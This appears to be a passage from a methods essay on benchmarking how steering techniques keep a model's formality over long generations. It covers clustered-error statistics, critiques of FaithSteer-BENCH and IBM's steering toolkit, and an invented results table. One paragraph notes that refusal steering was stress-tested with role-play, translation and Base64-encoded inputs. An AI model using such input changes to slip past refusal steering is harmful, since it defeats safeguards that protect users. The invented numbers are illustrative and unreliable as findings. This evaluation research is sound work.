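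The tester also needs to measure the model's ability late in the text, in case damage from the steering builds up. The tester could stop some outputs after 8,000 tokens and ask the model the usual mathematics and knowledge questions with the steering still on.

Matching on ability shows which technique gives the best text for a given amount of damage. It doesn't isolate how fast each technique's effect fades, because a technique that starts at 95% adherence can drop further than one that starts at 70%. To measure fading, the tester should run a second comparison in which all techniques start at the same adherence, for example 80%.

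### How much evidence is in 2,000 windows?

Suppose a tester generates 100 outputs and scores 20 windows in each. That makes 2,000 scores, but windows from the same output tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two windows in the same output is $\rho$, then $n$ outputs of $m$ windows carry as much information about average adherence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

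independent windows. This is the formula that Kohli applied to judges who make the same mistakes. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 2,000 windows are worth 2,000/10.5, or about 190. If 80% of them pass, the 95% interval is about 5.7 points either side, not the 1.8 points that 2,000 independent windows would give.

Cutting each of the same outputs into 40 shorter windows would raise the effective number only to about 195, assuming the correlation stayed the same. Generating another 100 outputs would double the original number to 381.

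Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same problem on standard tests whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored the grouping, but on another reading test it was only 1.10 times as large. Because the ratio varies between tests, a tester has to estimate the correlation within groups from the data instead of applying a standard correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

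Miller's other main recommendation is to give both models the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. Some prompts are hard for every technique, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without any extra data. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between two techniques in window $i$ for prompt $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average over all $N$ windows, the standard error that allows for both pairing and grouping is

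$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)\right)^{1/2}.$$

The two inner sums run over every pair of windows for the same prompt, so windows that rise and fall together increase the error.

Drift allows a simpler calculation. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the last window's score from the first window's to get the decline, then subtracts one technique's decline from the other's. This leaves one number per prompt, so the tester no longer needs to correct for grouping. The correlation between windows can even help, because if an output is unusually formal throughout, the extra formality raises both windows' scores equally and the subtraction removes it.

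Miller also gives a formula for how many prompts a test needs. If the difference in decline has a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts, 200 prompts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, but a difference of 5 points needs about 500. Generating several outputs per prompt helps less than adding prompts. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, just to reduce noise. In a drift test, lowering it would also change the text that the model has to continue.

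Before comparing techniques, the tester can compare one with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If two runs of the same prompted model often appear to drift at different rates, the intervals are too narrow or something in the set-up has changed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired and grouped comparisons, so benchmark developers wouldn't need to write their own statistical code.

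### What FaithSteer-BENCH offers

Ding and colleagues built FaithSteer-BENCH to test whether activation steering would be reliable in practice. They choose each method's strength on held-out data, then keep it fixed while they change the input, for example by giving the model a role to play, translating the question into Chinese or encoding it in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. A benchmark could vary generation length in the same way. A drift benchmark needs to keep the strength fixed because a developer can't choose a new one for every paragraph.

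Each method then faces three pass-or-fail gates:

- **Control.** The average probability of the desired answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and a measure of instability must stay low.
- **Ability.** Accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness.** Under the worst change to the input, the method must keep at least 80% of its original probability for the desired answer.

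The summary for refusal covers two steering methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. The difference-of-averages vector passed the ability gate on every model, and the classifier vector passed it on none. This difference may partly reflect how Ding and colleagues set the steering strength, because their main rule picks the strength that gives the most control. The classifier vector might have passed the ability gate at a weaker setting.

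The robustness gate can favor weak steering, a flaw that a drift benchmark should avoid. Only one combination passed, the difference-of-averages vector on Gemma-7B, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64. The same method failed on Llama 2 7B, where the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The questions have two options, so both ended near the 0.50 expected from guessing, and Gemma passed only because its probability started lower. A ratio of late to early adherence would favor weak steering in the same way. It is better to report the decline in points, together with the unsteered model's score at the same position.

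FaithSteer-BENCH also can't measure drift as it stands, because all its tasks are multiple-choice and the model never has to continue its own text. It covers four kinds of steering vector but not prompting, fine-tuning or RLHF. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing at a single fixed steering strength doesn't show the full trade-off.

### What IBM's toolkit offers

IBM has released software that could run much of the comparison. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering techniques by where they act: on the prompt, the model's weights, its activations and attention while it runs, or how it picks the next token. All four kinds share an interface, so a tester can swap or combine techniques without rewriting the test. The toolkit can also repeat each prompt several times, test a range of steering strengths and plot the trade-offs.

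Miehling and colleagues show this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method that makes the model pay more attention to its instructions. They tried strengths from 5 to 30. The best range was about 10 to 15, and above it the model wrote worse answers and followed the instructions less well. Someone who tested only a strength of 30 would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

Two of the toolkit's methods come close to the two activation set-ups in the protocol. One adds a vector at every position after the user's prompt, and the other makes its edit only during the first pass through the model. To add mid-text reminders, a developer would need to write a custom control for the generation loop, because the toolkit's prompt controls act before generation starts.

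The toolkit doesn't score text by position, so the windows, adherence curves and checks for early endings would all have to be added. It also can't automatically find each technique's best settings, though Miehling and colleagues plan to add this. They warn that a technique can have side effects that nobody thought to measure. Speed may be the most practical obstacle, because the comparison requires generating 143 million tokens. The toolkit relies on a software library that gives access to a model's internals but generates text much more slowly than specialised programs do.

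### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of windows that an independent checker rates as formal in 16,000-token outputs from 200 prompts. Every steered set-up keeps 95% of the model's ability at the start.

| Set-up | First 500 tokens | Up to 2,000 | Up to 8,000 | Last 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Token once | 90 | 88 | 80 | 71 |
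| Token repeated | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Prompt | 94 | 90 | 74 | 58 |
| Prompt with reminders | 93 | 91 | 86 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning | 85 | 85 | 83 | 80 |
| RLHF | 88 | 87 | 85 | 83 |
| Activation steering throughout | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Activation steering at the start | 84 | 78 | 61 | 47 |

*Each column shows the 500-token window that ends at that point.*

The prompt scores highest in the first window but second to last among the steered set-ups in the final one. It loses 36 points, while the single token loses 19. If the difference in decline has a standard deviation of 40 points across the 200 prompts, the 17-point gap has a 95% interval from about 11 to 23, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The unsteered model hardly changes, so the declines can't be explained by long texts becoming less formal in general.

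The difference between the repeated token and RLHF is much less clear. The token leads by 5 points at the end, but with the same standard deviation the interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5. With 500 prompts and the same lead, it would run from 1.5 to 8.5. The comparison would still be biased toward the token, because the token is repeated every 500 tokens and the RLHF model is given no reminders.

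With activation steering applied throughout, adherence looks stable at 82–84%, but the table doesn't show how much of its ability the model kept. If it had kept 95% at the start and only 80% at the end, the comparison would no longer be fair in the late windows. The tester would have to lower the steering strength until the ability scores matched there too, which would probably reduce adherence.

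### What would count for or against porby's prediction

porby predicted that conditioning would tend to do better than the RLHF used for GPT-4. Testing this takes two comparisons: a single token against plain RLHF, and a repeated token against an RLHF model that gets reminders at the same intervals. Both should use an independent checker.

"Tend to" needs a definition before the test begins. One reasonable choice is to count the prediction as supported if conditioning has higher average adherence than RLHF beyond the first 2,000 tokens, at equal ability, in at least two of the three conditions. The lead should be at least 3 points, with an interval that excludes zero. The result would count against the prediction if RLHF led by the same standard, or if the whole interval lay within 3 points of zero, since the prediction is that conditioning does better. Any other result would leave the question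 open. Ruling out a 3-point difference would take about 700 prompts if the standard deviation were still 40 points, even with an estimated difference of exactly zero.

By this standard, the invented results would be evidence against using a single token to control formality, since it ends 12 points behind RLHF. They would be inconclusive for repeated tokens.

porby's reasons need tests of their own. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* expects conditioning to win partly because it can take on more and more complex forms of steering. If so, its lead over RLHF should grow when a user asks for helpfulness, formality and no digits all at once. A lead that appeared with one condition and vanished with three would fit the prediction but not the explanation. The ability tests should also include calibration, since damage to calibration was porby's main evidence against RLHF.

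The benchmark should report flexibility separately from adherence. With five levels of helpfulness and five of formality, a user can ask a token-trained model for 25 combinations, while an RLHF model trained towards one target offers only that target. This flexibility could be a good reason to use tokens even if RLHF kept to its one target more reliably.

A win for ordinary prompts would be harder to interpret. porby treats every input token as a condition, so if prompting a model without RLHF worked better than RLHF, that would support the broad idea of steering by conditioning. But it wouldn't show that special tokens are worth training.

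The strength of the RLHF baseline also limits what any result can show. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to reproduce GPT-4's training, so the test can only use the best RLHF the tester can build, with the reward model, the penalty and the stopping point tuned as carefully as everything else. If the RLHF model barely improved on the unsteered one and conditioning beat it, the result would mostly show that the baseline was bad.
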